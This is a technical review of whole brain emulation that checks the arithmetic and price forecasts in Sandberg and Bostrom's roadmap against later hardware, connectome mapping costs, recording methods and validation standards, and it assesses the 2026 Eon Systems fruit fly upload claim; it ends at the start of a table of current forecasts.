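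Simulating the emulated brain's body and surroundings adds little to the computing required. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated about 10^14 FLOP/s for a detailed body with all its muscles, and several times that for surroundings convincing to every sense. Together these are less than a thousandth of the spiking network's requirement.

### Checking the arithmetic

The spiking network has 10^15 connections. Each takes 10 FLOP per update and needs 1,000 updates a second, which gives

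10^15 × 10 × 1,000 = 10^19 FLOP/s.

The roadmap has 10^18, so either the total or one of the inputs is wrong by a factor of ten.

The electrophysiology estimate has a similar problem in the other direction. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 10^3 FLOP per millisecond for each of 10^15 compartments, the small sections into which the model divides each neuron. That makes 10^21 FLOP/s, but they give a total of 10^22, which is correct only if each compartment needs 10^3 FLOP for every 0.1-millisecond time step.

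A separate table in the roadmap collects estimates of the brain's capacity, and its last row contains two larger mistakes. The row covers 10^11 neurons with 10^4 compartments each, with every compartment running the Hodgkin-Huxley equations at 1,200 FLOP. One mistake is counting this as 1,200 FLOP per second, which gives a total of 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Simulating one millisecond takes 1,200 FLOP, so the total should be 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which agrees with the lower reading of the electrophysiology level.

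The same row gives each compartment 14 one-byte values, or 112 bits. The memory should therefore be

10^11 × 10^4 × 112 = 1.12 × 10^17 bits,

or 14,000 terabytes. The roadmap has 1.12 × 10^28 bits. The ratio between the two is exactly 10^11, the number of neurons, so Sandberg and Bostrom probably multiplied by the neurons twice. A comparison with their own levels would have exposed the mistake, since 1.12 × 10^28 bits is over four times the memory they allow for tracking every molecule in the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues nevertheless repeated the figure in 2025 as the top of the range for storage.

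The most consequential mistake concerns money. For supercomputers, the roadmap's formula is

FLOP/s per dollar = 1.026 × 10^7 × 10^((year − 2008)/3.7).

The heading of the supercomputer column says $1 million, but every year in the column fits a budget of $100 million. The starting value comes from Roadrunner, which cost about $100 million and ran at 1.026 × 10^15 FLOP/s. For $1 million, the formula gives about 10^13 FLOP/s in 2008. Reaching 10^18 takes almost five more factors of ten, at 3.7 years each, which leads to 2026. The table has 2019, the correct year for $100 million. The years for ordinary computers do fit $1 million, so the two columns compare budgets that differ by a factor of a hundred.

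A note under the table compounds this with an instruction to subtract 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates for a project with $1 billion. That moves the date for the spiking network to 2008, when $1 billion at Roadrunner's price would have bought only 10^16 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the requirement. The correct adjustment is 3.7 years, because the supercomputer dates are already based on a budget of $100 million.

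The next table recalculates the supercomputer dates, rounding down as the roadmap does.

| Level | Printed year | Same requirement, $1 million | Corrected requirement, $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 2019 | 2026 | 2030 |
| Electrophysiology | 2033 | 2041 | 2037 to 2041 |
| Metabolome | 2044 | 2052 | 2052 |
| Proteome | 2048 | 2056 | 2056 |

Each of these corrections matters less than the choice of level, but they do matter for scoring the roadmap. Someone who took the label literally would blame the price trend for the failure of the forecast for 2019, when much of the miss came from a mislabelled budget.

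### What happened to prices

The formula for ordinary computers is

FLOP/s per dollar = 2.33 × 10^6 × 10^(0.88 × (year − 2007)/5.6),

which makes computing ten times cheaper every 6.4 years instead of every 3.7. By 2024 the two formulas differ by a factor of 200. The El Capitan supercomputer, which ran at 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s that year, gives a fair test if it cost about $600 million, the figure Zanichelli and colleagues give as typical for such machines.

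| Forecast or machine | Year | FLOP/s per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer formula | 2024 | 2.2 × 10^11 |
| Ordinary-computer formula | 2024 | 1.1 × 10^9 |
| El Capitan, 64-bit | 2024 | 2.9 × 10^9 |
| H100 chip, 16-bit, at about $30,000 | 2024 | 3.3 × 10^10 |
| RTX 5080 graphics card, 64-bit | 2025 | 8.8 × 10^8 |
| RTX 5080 graphics card, 16-bit | 2025 | 2.3 × 10^11 |

Compared like for like with Roadrunner, the optimistic formula's estimate was about 75 times too high. Both formulas use 2007 dollars, and adjusting for inflation would narrow the gap to about 50 times. From Roadrunner to El Capitan, supercomputing became ten times cheaper every 6.5 years, almost exactly the rate Sandberg and Bostrom expected for ordinary computers.

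The optimistic formula looks much better when compared with low-precision chips. An H100 falls short of it by a factor of about seven, and the RTX 5080 by less than two. These prices leave out the rest of the computer, and the consumer card has little memory and no fast way to exchange data with thousands of others. But an emulation probably doesn't need 64-bit numbers, so the 16-bit comparison is more relevant. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that graphics cards might already cost only $0.20 per billion FLOP/s in 2008, nearly 500 times better than Roadrunner, and that emulations able to run on such hardware could arrive much sooner.

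A third formula forecasts the speed of the 500th-fastest supercomputer, regardless of price. It starts from 9 × 10^6 FLOP/s in 2008, which must be an error for 9 × 10^12, and assumes that speed grows tenfold every 3.9 years. With that correction, the formula gives 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP/s for 2024. The 500th-fastest machine in November 2024 ran at about 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, nearly 50 times slower. The roadmap warns that the growth, which came partly from adding processors, might soon run into limits on energy, cooling and space.

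Memory fell further behind its forecast than processors did. Sandberg and Bostrom expected memory to become ten times cheaper every 4.8 years, so that by 2019 $1 million would buy the spiking network's 8,000 terabytes, at 12.5 cents a gigabyte. Their trend implied a price of less than two cents a gigabyte by 2023, but the actual price was two or three dollars, roughly a hundred times higher. At that price, 8,000 terabytes would have cost $16 million to $24 million.

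These results undermine the roadmap's main conclusion, that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiology is detailed enough. If computing starts at El Capitan's price and becomes ten times cheaper every 6.5 years, $1 million will buy 10^22 FLOP/s in about 2066, close to the roadmap's cautious date of 2068. A project with $1 billion could afford that much computing in about 2047, or in about 2040 if it can use H100s at full 16-bit speed. The conclusion could therefore still hold, but only for a very rich project. All these dates assume that computing keeps getting cheaper at the recent rate for decades.

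### The estimates of 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues made new estimates for two kinds of model. The one that needs less computing uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which add up incoming signals, gradually lose the accumulated charge, and fire when it passes a threshold. Each neuron takes 4 to 40 FLOP per simulated millisecond. The synapses produce a current that rises and fades after each spike.

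The more complex model divides each neuron into five compartments and applies the Hodgkin-Huxley equations to each, so the neuron's branches can process signals separately. Its synapses also weaken with heavy use and recover over a few seconds.

Neither model includes glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), neuromodulation (in which chemicals such as dopamine change how whole circuits respond), or the lasting synaptic changes that long-term learning requires. Without those synaptic changes, an emulation could not form new memories, so it would fall short of the roadmap's standard, which requires the full learning capacity of the species. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the second model is not an upper limit, and that a faithful model of a neuron might need hundreds of compartments.

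*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, web edition) estimates that emulating a human brain would take about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory. For a mouse brain, it estimates 5 × 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s and one or two terabytes.

The human figure equals the roadmap's spiking-network requirement once its arithmetic is corrected. The mouse figures also agree, because Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a mouse has 0.1% as many synapses as a person, and 0.1% of 10^19 is 10^16. This agreement suggests the multiplication is right, but it is little evidence that the level is right, since both estimates count neurons and synapses and assume a fairly simple model of each.

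The full report gives a much lower figure for the mouse, about 10^14 FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues base it on 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron, and a mouse has about 70 million neurons. That is too little computing to update thousands of synapses per neuron at every time step. The web edition's densities and volumes imply about 2 × 10^11 synapses in a mouse brain. If each synapse takes two to five FLOP per update and the model updates it 10,000 times a second, the total is 4 × 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, which matches the higher estimate. The lower estimate probably leaves out most of the computation at synapses.

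The human memory figure also looks low. Dividing 3,000 terabytes among 86 billion neurons gives 35 kilobytes per neuron, or 3.5 bytes per synapse with the roadmap's 10,000 synapses per neuron. That is less than a single 32-bit number takes up. The estimate is high enough only if the brain has closer to 10^14 synapses than 10^15, and Carlsmith's plausible range includes both.

### Why fast chips aren't enough

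The roadmap's figures show why memory is a bigger obstacle than processing speed, especially for the spiking network. An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s, has 80 gigabytes of memory, and can read about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second from it. The table shows how many H100s each part of a real-time simulation would need, assuming 10^19 FLOP/s for the spiking network and 10^22 for electrophysiology.

| What sets the number of chips | Spiking network | Electrophysiology |
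|---|---|---|
| Doing the arithmetic | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Holding the model in memory | 100,000 | 125,000 |
| Reading the whole model at every step | 2.4 million | 30 million |

Memory bandwidth would limit the spiking network more than arithmetic would. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could barely hold the model, and each chip would need 24 milliseconds to read its own memory once. If each step simulated one millisecond, the emulation would run 24 times slower than real time, with the arithmetic circuits mostly idle. Communication between chips would slow it further. A more detailed neuron model does more arithmetic on each number it reads, so its demands on arithmetic and memory bandwidth are more balanced.

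Hardware trends have made this problem worse. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, over the past two decades or so, peak arithmetic speed has tripled every two years, while in each two-year period the speed of reading memory has grown only 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold. In their comparison, El Capitan is about 42,400 times as fast as Japan's 2004 Earth Simulator but has only 540 times as much memory. El Capitan exceeds the 10^18 FLOP/s that the roadmap gives for a spiking network, but its 5,400 terabytes are only two-thirds of the memory the roadmap gives.

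Sandberg and Bostrom had already found that memory capacity was growing much faster than memory speed. They suggested that emulations might need many processors, each with its own small memory, instead of a few powerful ones.

Better software could greatly reduce the computing needed. The requirements so far assume that the computer updates every synapse at every step. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. If that happens once a second on average, a simulation with millisecond steps makes a thousandth as many synaptic updates. The spiking network's arithmetic for synapses falls from 10^19 FLOP/s to 10^16, and the bytes it has to read fall by the same factor. It still needs the same amount of memory, because the computer has to store silent synapses too.

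Event-driven methods suit some models better than others. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons change continuously, so they still need regular updates. Tracking events also takes a lot of computing when many neurons fire at once. Intel's Hala Point, a machine built for event-driven computing, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. That is about 110 synapses per neuron, compared with thousands per neuron in a mammal's brain.

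A cluster large enough to run the simplest human-sized models probably already exists. xAI's original Colossus had 100,000 H100s, which could in theory perform 10^20 FLOP/s and had 8,000 terabytes of memory, exactly the figure in the roadmap. At $30,000 each, the chips alone cost about $3 billion.

### The largest simulations

According to Sandberg and Bostrom, Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network with as many neurons and synapses as a human brain (10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses) in 2005, on a cluster of only 27 processors. Each second of brain activity took 4.2 million seconds, or about seven weeks, to simulate. He avoided storing the connections by wiring the neurons at random and regenerating the wiring whenever the program needed it.

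Past simulations also offer a check on the requirements that doesn't depend on counting operations in advance. Multiplying a machine's speed by its slowdown gives the speed it would have needed to run in real time. Scaling that up to 10^15 synapses gives a rough figure for a human brain:

machine speed × slowdown × 10^15 / synapses simulated.

The first three rows of the table use data from the roadmap. For Izhikevich's cluster, the calculation assumes one operation per processor tick.

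| Simulation | Neuron model | Neurons | Synapses | Slowdown | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | Two-variable spiking | 10^11 | 10^15 | 4.2 million | 3 × 10^17 |
| Djurfeldt and colleagues, 2006 | Six compartments | 2.2 × 10^7 | 1.1 × 10^10 | 5,942 | 6 × 10^21 |
| Frye and colleagues, 2007 | Simple spiking, with learning | 8 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^10 | 10 | 2 × 10^18 |
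| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | Hundreds of compartments | about 10^7 | 2.6 × 10^10 | about 30 | 5 × 10^23 |

The simple models would need between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP/s, and the figure for the six-compartment model is close to the roadmap's estimate for the electrophysiology level. These results are decent support for the estimates at those two levels. The scaling is crude, though, because it assumes that the work grows in proportion to the number of synapses, and communication between processors usually makes large simulations less efficient than small ones.

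The mouse simulation is the most detailed of the four. *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation* (Neuroscience News) describes a model of almost ten million neurons in 86 connected regions, which ran on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. The model used biological data from the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation. It is intended for "virtual experiments" on the cortex, according to the Allen Institute's *one of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025). Fugaku runs at about 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s and took roughly half a minute to simulate each second of activity. The model left out long-term learning and neuromodulation, and it covered only about a seventh of a mouse brain's neurons. If this much detail proves necessary, simulating a human brain would require about fifty times the roadmap's figure for electrophysiology.

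The best-known recent simulation at human scale is by Lu and colleagues (2024), who used about 14,000 graphics chips, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. It had 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and ran dozens of times slower than real time. That is about 560 synapses per neuron, and the total is about a twentieth of the 10^15 synapses in the roadmap. Lu and colleagues based the connections between regions on brain scans of a living person, which improves on random wiring. But such scans show bundles of nerve fibres, not individual synapses, so the model couldn't copy the person's wiring at the level where memories are probably stored.

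### What size doesn't test

A human-scale simulation tests whether a machine can hold as many neurons and synapses as a human brain has, pass spikes between thousands of chips, and keep the calculation stable. Solving these engineering problems rules out the claim that human scale is beyond any computer. The slowdown also shows how far real performance falls below a chip's rated speed, which can't be determined by counting operations.

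A simulation's size alone is no evidence that it has the right level of detail or the right connections. If Lu and colleagues had randomly shuffled the synapses within each region, their simulation would have used the same memory and about as much arithmetic. After such a shuffle, an emulation of a particular person would no longer be an emulation of that person. By the roadmap's definition, none of these projects is an emulation, because none reproduces the internal mechanism of an actual brain.

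So a forecaster shouldn't date the first upload by extrapolating the neuron count of the largest simulation, since that method would put it in 2005. The hardware dates are better treated as the earliest possible dates for each level of detail, and for simple spiking models that date has arrived or is only a few years away. Allen Institute's *how far are we from a human brain simulation* nevertheless puts human emulation "likely a few decades away". *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* explains the gap by identifying a lack of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier.

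Researchers can use small brains to test how much detail a simulation needs, which they can't do with large ones. The fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, few enough for one graphics chip to simulate, and researchers have mapped their connections. They can run the same brain at two levels of detail and see whether the less detailed version behaves differently. If a spiking network matched a model with ion channels across many tasks, including learning, that would be evidence that simulating a human brain takes about 10^19 FLOP/s. If it matched only after researchers added neurotransmitter concentrations, the likely requirement would move towards 10^25 FLOP/s. At the rate supercomputer prices have fallen since 2008, the higher requirement would become affordable 39 years later than the lower one, a bigger change than all the corrections to the roadmap's arithmetic combined.

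## Scanning, modelling and checking a brain emulation

Besides having enough computing power, anyone emulating a brain has to scan it, turn the scan into a working model, and check that the model works the way the brain did. Without an agreed check, anyone can claim success, as one company did in 2026.

### What would count as success

Unlike an emulation, a simulation only has to match a brain's outward behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might copy the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer would recall the memory or say that there was none.

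Zanichelli and colleagues call their lowest standard a "minimal brain emulation". Such a model must include nearly all of the brain's neurons, connect them according to an accurate map of the synapses, distinguish a variety of cell types, and run on the timescale of spikes. Each neuron can be a single point with no internal structure. On the report's website, "whole brain" means at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, but in the full report it means 90% of the neurons. A model that meets the standard is only a candidate and may still be inaccurate.

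Schons, a physician who led the work on the 2025 report, sets a stricter standard in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. A model counts as "biologically faithful" only if its neurons have several compartments, its connections can grow and disappear, it includes non-neuronal cells and interacting chemical signals such as dopamine, and it controls a virtual body.

ZAPBench, the Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark, tests how well a model predicts a brain's activity. Lueckmann and colleagues (2025) recorded over 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish, about once a second for two hours. They held the fish's head still and left its tail free while it watched displays such as moving stripes and flashes of light. A model receives a stretch of this activity and predicts what comes next. Its score is the mean absolute error, the average gap between the predicted and recorded values. Models are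 trained on part of the data from eight experimental conditions, then tested on unseen data from those eight and from a ninth. So far, models have predicted the next second better than later ones, and training one of them on two other fish didn't help.

A low error on ZAPBench wouldn't make a model an emulation. One of the models tested treats the recording as a video and predicts future frames, without representing individual neurons or their connections. The recording also has only one measurement a second, which is too slow to capture individual spikes.

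The "embodied Turing test" instead judges a model by its behaviour. The model passes if nobody can distinguish its virtual body's behaviour from a recording of the real animal. Schons writes that every current model fails. But passing would be only weak evidence that a model reproduces the animal's brain. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary artificial neural network to make a virtual fly walk and fly along paths recorded from real flies, without using a fly's wiring.

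Checks on human-scale models are weaker still. Lu and colleagues modelled the brain of their project's leader, Jianfeng Feng, and found moderate correlations between the model's predictions and his fMRI scans, which measure blood oxygen. Each point in a scan averages tens of thousands of neurons over one to three seconds, so the comparison can't show whether the model connects individual neurons correctly.

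A better test is to silence or stimulate the same neurons in the model and in the animal, then compare the effects. A model that merely imitates normal behaviour would probably not show the same effects as the animal.

### Mapping the connections

To map a connectome, researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a job called proofreading.

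| Animal | Neurons | Largest map at the level of synapses |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (roundworm) | 300 | Whole nervous system, 1986; about ten more since |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned; proofreading unfinished in 2025 |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole female brain, 2024; male brain and nerve cord, 2025 |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex with 120,000 neurons, partly proofread |
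| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex; 104 neurons fully proofread |

The 1986 worm map took 15 years and combined tissue from five worms. It took another 38 years to go from mapping 300 neurons to mapping 140,000, so the number doubled every 4.3 years on average. At that pace, researchers would map a whole mouse brain in about 2062 and a human brain in about 2106. Those dates depend on two data points, and progress between them was uneven, with a long pause before image recognition improved in the 2010s.

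Cost is a better guide because it shows what a larger project could do now. Schons puts the inflation-adjusted cost per neuron at about $16,500 for the original worm map, $214 for the fruit fly and $100 for the larval zebrafish. Rodent neurons still cost about $1,000 each. Zanichelli and colleagues project about $1 per neuron by 2030. The table multiplies each price by the number of neurons.

| Price per neuron | Source of the price | Mouse brain | Human brain |
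|---|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | Worm, 1980s | $1.2 trillion | $1,400 trillion |
| $1,000 | Rodents, 2025 | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 | Larval zebrafish, 2025 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | Projection for 2030 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| $0.10 | No date given | $7 million | $8.6 billion |

Between 1986 and 2025 the price halved every 5.3 years. To fall from $100 to $1 by 2030, it would have to halve every nine months, seven times as fast. At the old rate it would reach $1 in about 2060.

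The case for a sudden fall is that AI is taking over proofreading. An estimate for the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, assumed that people could proofread about 800 cubic micrometres of mouse brain an hour. Schons calculates from a recent Google paper that the rate is now about 67,200, or 84 times as fast. But that doesn't make the whole map 84 times cheaper. If proofreading costs 50 times as much as everything else combined, as Schons suggests it easily can, the total falls by a factor of

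(50 + 1) / (50/84 + 1) ≈ 32.

That would cut the cost per mouse neuron from $1,000 to about $31. Reaching $1 also requires much cheaper imaging. Expansion microscopy might provide it by swelling the tissue up to 20 to 40 times its original size, so that an ordinary light microscope can show synapses. E11 Bio, a research non-profit, is developing protein "barcodes" that identify which fragments belong to the same neuron, so nobody has to trace them. Barcoding requires genetic engineering, so it won't easily transfer to people.

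Schons budgets $200 million to $300 million for a first mouse connectome and $50 million to $75 million for each later one. That is $3 to $4 per neuron for the first and about $1 for the rest, so the projected price leaves out much of the cost of building the facilities.

Price per neuron is also misleading because neurons differ so much in size. Dividing brain volume by neuron count gives about 290 cubic micrometres of tissue per neuron in a fruit fly, 800 in a larval zebrafish, 6,300 in a mouse and 14,000 in a person. The zebrafish price is equivalent to $125 million per cubic millimetre, close to the $100 million that the MICrONS project spent recording and mapping its cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. At those prices, a whole mouse brain would cost $44 billion to $55 billion, six to eight times as much as the $100 price per neuron implies.

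The software also has more chances to make mistakes on long neurons. A fibre one centimetre long crosses about 670,000 slices of 15 nanometres. If the software makes one mistake per 100,000 slices, it will make about seven on that fibre. A fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread, and a complex mouse neuron can take 40 hours.

### Recording the activity

A connectome shows which neurons can pass signals to each other. Researchers need recordings from living brains to find out how those neurons respond. Nobody has yet recorded 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time.

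| Animal | Share of neurons recorded | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Larval zebrafish | about 80% | 70,000 to 80,000 neurons, once a second |
| *C. elegans* | about 50% | 150 neurons, 1.7 times a second, in 16-minute sessions |
| Mouse | 1 to 2% | Up to a million neurons, 6 to 10 times a second |
| Fruit fly | about 1% | 1,500 neurons, 8 to 12 times a second |
| Human | almost none | Hundreds of neurons, through implanted electrodes |

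The fruit fly's brain is harder to record than its size suggests because its neurons are small and tightly packed, and air-filled tubes in the brain scatter light. Most of these recordings detect calcium, which changes too slowly to show every spike, and some fly neurons fire more than 200 times a second. Newer methods that detect voltage can take 200 images a second and have covered a quarter to a third of a zebrafish brain, but the published data came from a single fish.

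According to Zanichelli and colleagues, data acquisition capacity has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. Going from recording a million mouse neurons ten times a second to recording all 70 million neurons 200 times a second requires a 1,400-fold increase. At fivefold per decade, that increase would take about 45 years, until around 2070. This agrees with Schons, who doubts that whole-brain recording in mice will arrive before late this century, if at all.

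### Why a connectome isn't enough

Studies of the worm provide the best evidence that wiring alone doesn't determine how a brain behaves. Electron microscope images show where a synapse is but reveal little about its chemistry, so modellers have to estimate how strongly and quickly it acts. Randi and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in worms' heads with light and measured the response across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the connectome, because neurons also release chemicals that reach other cells without passing through a synapse.

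Detailed models have far more adjustable parameters than the available recordings can determine. Schons notes that a single model neuron can easily have 50,000, which makes seven billion for a fruit fly. Quite different sets of values may then fit the same data, so a model can reproduce a recording with the wrong values.

Simeon and colleagues (2024) give a rare estimate of how much data prediction might take. They trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and predicted activity about 20 steps ahead, with each step lasting 0.7 seconds. Doubling the data reduced the error of one kind of network by a factor of 1.57. Suppose predicting 180 steps, about two minutes, requires a ninefold smaller error. That would take

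log(9) / log(1.57) ≈ 4.9 doublings,

or about 30 times as much data. Zanichelli and colleagues put this at roughly 8,400 worms. Models that already include the connectome might need fewer, since these networks had to learn everything from the recordings.

Experiments that activate or silence neurons provide more information than passive recordings. A fruit fly has about 20 billion possible pairs of neurons, far too many to test. Pospisil and colleagues (2024) point out that only 0.01% of the pairs are connected by synapses, so testing just those would cut the number of tests ten-thousandfold. This assumes that neurons without a direct connection barely affect each other, which the worm results give some reason to doubt.

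Other results suggest the wiring might be enough for some purposes. Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a model of 127,400 fruit fly neurons, using the connectome and the predicted chemical type of each neuron. They fitted only one parameter, which sets the strength of all synapses. They chose its value by matching the response of one feeding muscle's motor neuron to a sugar signal. They then tested the model on feeding and grooming, partly by silencing or activating neurons in real flies, and 91% of its 164 predictions were correct.

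That is impressive for a model with one fitted number, but the tests covered only a few well-studied circuits. The model can't learn, its neurons fire only when stimulated, and it treats dopamine as simple excitation.

Emulating larger brains will require inferring activity from structure, because nobody expects to record them completely any time soon. Schons suggests training AI on tissue that researchers have both recorded and mapped, as developers train speech recognition on audio paired with text. Holler and colleagues gave this idea some support in 2021, when they found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex predicts its strength. But Schons describes the approach as speculative and says it might fail entirely.

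### Sandberg's Monte Carlo model

In each scenario of his 2014 model, Sandberg dates emulation by whichever requirement arrives last:

arrival = the latest of (computing date, scanning date, neuroscience date).

Taking the latest of the three dates makes the overall forecast later than the forecast for any one part. If each part had an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three would be ready by then would be one in eight.

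For the computing date, Sandberg drew the level of detail at random from a range centred near electrophysiology, then drew a budget and a future trend in computing prices. For the scanning and neuroscience dates, he assumed that serious work on scanning would begin at a random time in the following 30 years. He assumed scanning would take about another decade, by analogy with the Human Genome Project. He gave neuroscience a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years, because he saw no good way to estimate how long it would take.

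The table gives his results for three versions of the trend in computing. The dates cover only scenarios in which emulation arrives.

| Trend in computing | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by | Computing last | Neuroscience last | Scanning last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, main data set | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 56% | 35% | 8% |
| S-curve, older data set | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 32% | 51% | 17% |
| Steady exponential | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | Usually | Rarely | Rarely |

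Using the older data set raises the chance of arrival before 2040 from 2.4% to 10% and makes neuroscience the most common bottleneck. Changing the shape of the computing curve moves the median arrival date by 51 years. The exponential curve gives late dates because it follows the slow long-run trend in computing and misses the faster growth of recent decades.

If we include the 20% of scenarios in which computing never becomes good enough, the chance of emulation by 2064 falls to about 40%. With the older data, those scenarios make up 51% of the total, and the chance of emulation by 2059 is about 25%. Both estimates are still optimistic, because Sandberg assumed that neuroscience would eventually succeed.

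The 2025 report seems to contradict Sandberg because it identifies data as the main barrier, whereas in his estimates computing most often arrives last. They differ partly because Sandberg was estimating what would finally delay a human emulation, while Zanichelli and colleagues were describing what limits today's models. Most of those are models of small animals' brains, which present computers can easily run.

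But Sandberg probably underestimated how hard scanning will be. His assumptions put the average date for human brain scanning at about 2041, and he set no limit on its cost. To map a human brain for $1 billion, his maximum budget for computing, the price would have to fall to about 1.2 cents per neuron. Starting from $100 in 2025, that would happen in about 2094 if the price kept halving every 5.3 years, or in about 2035 if it halved every nine months. His median lies between these dates, so the price of scanning could easily determine the outcome.

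Which technology arrives last also affects how much warning people get. If computing is last, researchers will probably emulate small animals well before they have enough computing power to emulate a human brain. If neuroscience is last, a breakthrough could come suddenly after decades of apparent failure, and computers might by then be cheap enough to run a great many copies of an emulation at once.

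### Promises that have come due

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005. At a 2009 TED conference in Oxford, he said his team could build a human brain within ten years. The European Union's Human Brain Project, launched in 2013 with roughly €1 billion over a decade, had related goals.

Neither project had produced an emulated human brain by 2019, or by the time the Human Brain Project ended in 2023. Schons credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data, and mentions a partial rat brain model of 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of the number in a rat's brain and one for every 20,000 in a human brain. The modellers had to make assumptions about how the neurons were connected, because nobody had mapped that much rat brain.

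Whether Markram's promise failed depends on what "a human brain" means. Eugene Izhikevich had already built a simulation with enough neurons in 2005, but if the term means a minimal brain emulation, the promise failed by a wide margin.

Attempts to emulate the worm have also taken much longer than people expected. David Dalrymple, who ran a worm project called Nemaload, wrote in 2011 that he would be extremely surprised if the problem were still open in 2020. Nemaload ended in 2013. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a virtual worm that can crawl, but in the version its developers described in 2018, signals passed only from the neurons to the body.

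BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues released in 2024, closed that loop. Its virtual worm moves in a realistic zigzag towards a simulated chemical. But it has only 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, and the researchers checked five of them against electrical recordings from real cells. They set the synapses' properties by searching for values that reproduced recorded activity, so the model's match to that activity is weak evidence that the values are right.

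No worm model meets even the minimal standard forty years after the worm's connections were first mapped, although a home computer can run 300 detailed neurons. Money may be part of the reason. OpenWorm lists about 125 contributors, and Stephen Larson, who used to lead it, has said that the project relied on other scientists' data and couldn't choose what to collect. Schons also points out that researchers had no whole insect connectomes when these projects began. That is a fair reason to expect faster progress now, but the delay should still count against any forecast that a brain thousands of times larger will be emulated soon.

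### The fruit fly claims of 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, posted a video of a virtual fly. The company had connected the model by Shiu and colleagues to NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual fly body. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), claimed "91% behavior accuracy".

The 91% appears to come from the 2024 study, which measured how often the model correctly predicted the effects of activating or silencing neurons. That model had no body, so the figure does not measure how closely Eon's virtual fly behaves like a real one.

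The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reports that Eon's model has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The table compares the model with the standard for a minimal brain emulation.

| Requirement | Eon's fly |
|---|---|
| Nearly all neurons | About 90% of the brain's 140,000 |
| Accurate map of synapses | Yes for the brain, but not for the nerves that control the body |
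| A variety of cell types | Mainly excitatory and inhibitory |
| At least point neurons | Yes |
| Timescale of spikes | Yes |

Eon's model is therefore right at the 90% threshold for a whole brain and below the 95% one. It falls further short if the fly's nerve cord counts, because the brain and cord together have about 166,000 neurons. It also fails most of Schons's stricter requirements. Andregg acknowledged that the simulated fly can't form long-term memories and that Eon couldn't trace the motor neurons, because nobody had scanned the body of the fly whose brain was mapped. Eon instead linked brain activity that normally accompanies certain movements to the virtual body.

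That link is the weakest part of the claim. NeuroMechFly has its own methods for producing walking and grooming, so a video of lifelike leg movements doesn't show that the emulated brain controls each leg. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that neuroscientists asked how the model could control a body without the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and that some accused Eon of gross misrepresentation. Two days after Andregg's post, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the fly as "very much a work-in-progress".

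About two weeks after the announcement, another group released a deliberately absurd counterexample. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a neural network based on a worm's connectome that controls a virtual fly's body. After reinforcement learning, the hybrid moved convincingly, even though no such animal could exist. A peer reviewer of the resulting paper, *The digital sphinx*, considered it mainly a rebuttal of Eon.

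*The digital sphinx* shows that convincing movement is poor evidence of an emulated brain. It doesn't show that the wiring in Eon's model is irrelevant, because the underlying brain model had passed real tests on feeding and grooming. Eon could check whether the wiring matters by shuffling the connections at random and running the same virtual fly again. If the behaviour barely changed, the connectome wasn't producing it. Eon could also silence particular neurons in the virtual fly and compare the results with real flies.

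Even people close to Eon objected. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, as saying he privately advised Eon not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed success criteria and ways to measure them.

### Current forecasts

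Few people publish dated forecasts of brain emulation, and most of those who do have a stake in the field.

| Forecaster | Target | Date | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eon, 2026 | Mouse | By about 2028 | Company developing emulation |
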